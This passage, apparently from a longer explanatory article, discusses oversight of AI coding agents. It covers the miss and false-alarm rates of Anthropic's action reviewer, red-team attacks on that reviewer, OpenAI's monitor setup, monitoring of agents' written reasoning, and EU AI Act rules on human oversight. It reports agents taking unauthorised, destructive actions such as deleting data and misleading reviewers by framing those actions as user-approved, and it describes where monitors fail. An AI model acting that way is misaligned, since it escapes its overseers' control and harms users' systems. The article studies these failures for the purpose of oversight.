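| 31 seconds | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 0 |

A very simple program can therefore beat a much more sophisticated one if the sophisticated one is slow enough. But the game tests reaction more than oversight. The simple program won by attacking before GPT-3.5 could respond, without having to judge GPT-3.5's plans. An overseer has to recognise bad steps, and extra time helps only if it is capable of recognising them.

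Anthropic's reviewer is a more relevant case. In Anthropic's tests, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than the Opus models that many Claude Code users run. Its fast first stage answered yes or no without reasoning.

| Version of the reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast stage, then reasoning about flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% |

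The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged. It can clear those actions but can't flag new ones, so it could not have reduced the number of bad actions missed. The figures show that a quick, crude reviewer can catch most bad actions if it is allowed many false alarms. Slower thought then clears false alarms but also lets some bad actions through.

A faster reviewer could also check each action several times. If its errors were independent, two checks by the full system would miss only 0.17², or about 3%, of the overreaching actions. However, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A second check would probably make the same mistake. Extra time likewise did not help Ben, the imaginary solver, on the half of his problems that he had no chance of solving.

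The experiment with testers also suggests that people and the automated reviewer tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands seem to be harder for everyone, so adding more weak reviewers would help less than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, about 15 testers who each had a 13.6% chance of spotting any dangerous command would together match the reviewer's 89%.

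Better information did help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with artificial attacks and found weaknesses. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

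OpenAI relies mainly on the quality of its monitors. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reply apparently from the company says it makes sense, on balance, to use its most powerful models as the main monitors. Older models also check the same runs. One reason to keep them is that a monitor closely related to the agent may share its blind spots. These arrangements, like the limits of model judges in mathematics and programming, suggest that a fast, weak overseer works best as a first filter for a better one.

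### When a model writes out its reasoning

A stronger model isn't necessarily harder to supervise if it reasons at length before it acts. If PocketOS's agent had written down its guess about the staging copy, a reviewer could have questioned it before the deletion. With shorter reasoning, the reviewer would have only the command to judge.

ByteDance's programming model wrote about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, in a single attempt. A human reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need three hours to read them. Another model can read them much faster than the first one wrote them, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text largely in parallel. An AI overseer can therefore keep up without anyone having to slow the agent down.

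However, giving a reviewer more text doesn't always improve its judgements. Anthropic found that its reviewer was worse at judging real overreaching actions when it could see the agent's messages and command results. An agent can describe an unauthorised action as something the user has already approved, which may mislead the reviewer. Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and treats monitoring of the agent's reasoning as a separate, complementary check.

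Written reasoning may also omit factors that influenced the action. For example, GPT-6 Astra reportedly repeats layers, which produces no text for a reviewer to read.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

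The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, and on that timetable nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

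Article 14 might not have covered either incident even if both had happened in Europe after those dates. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts much research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about which of these describes OpenAI's training runs.

The article doesn't specify how many dangerous actions an overseer must catch, or how quickly. But it requires oversight to be effective, so a company whose staff approved commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did would struggle to show that it complied. A stop button would not be enough if the system could cause damage in nine seconds.

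Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. If an exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. The rule protects someone whose loan application a computer rejects, but it has little bearing on an agent that deletes files.

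Australia is considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome. Such a duty could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach.
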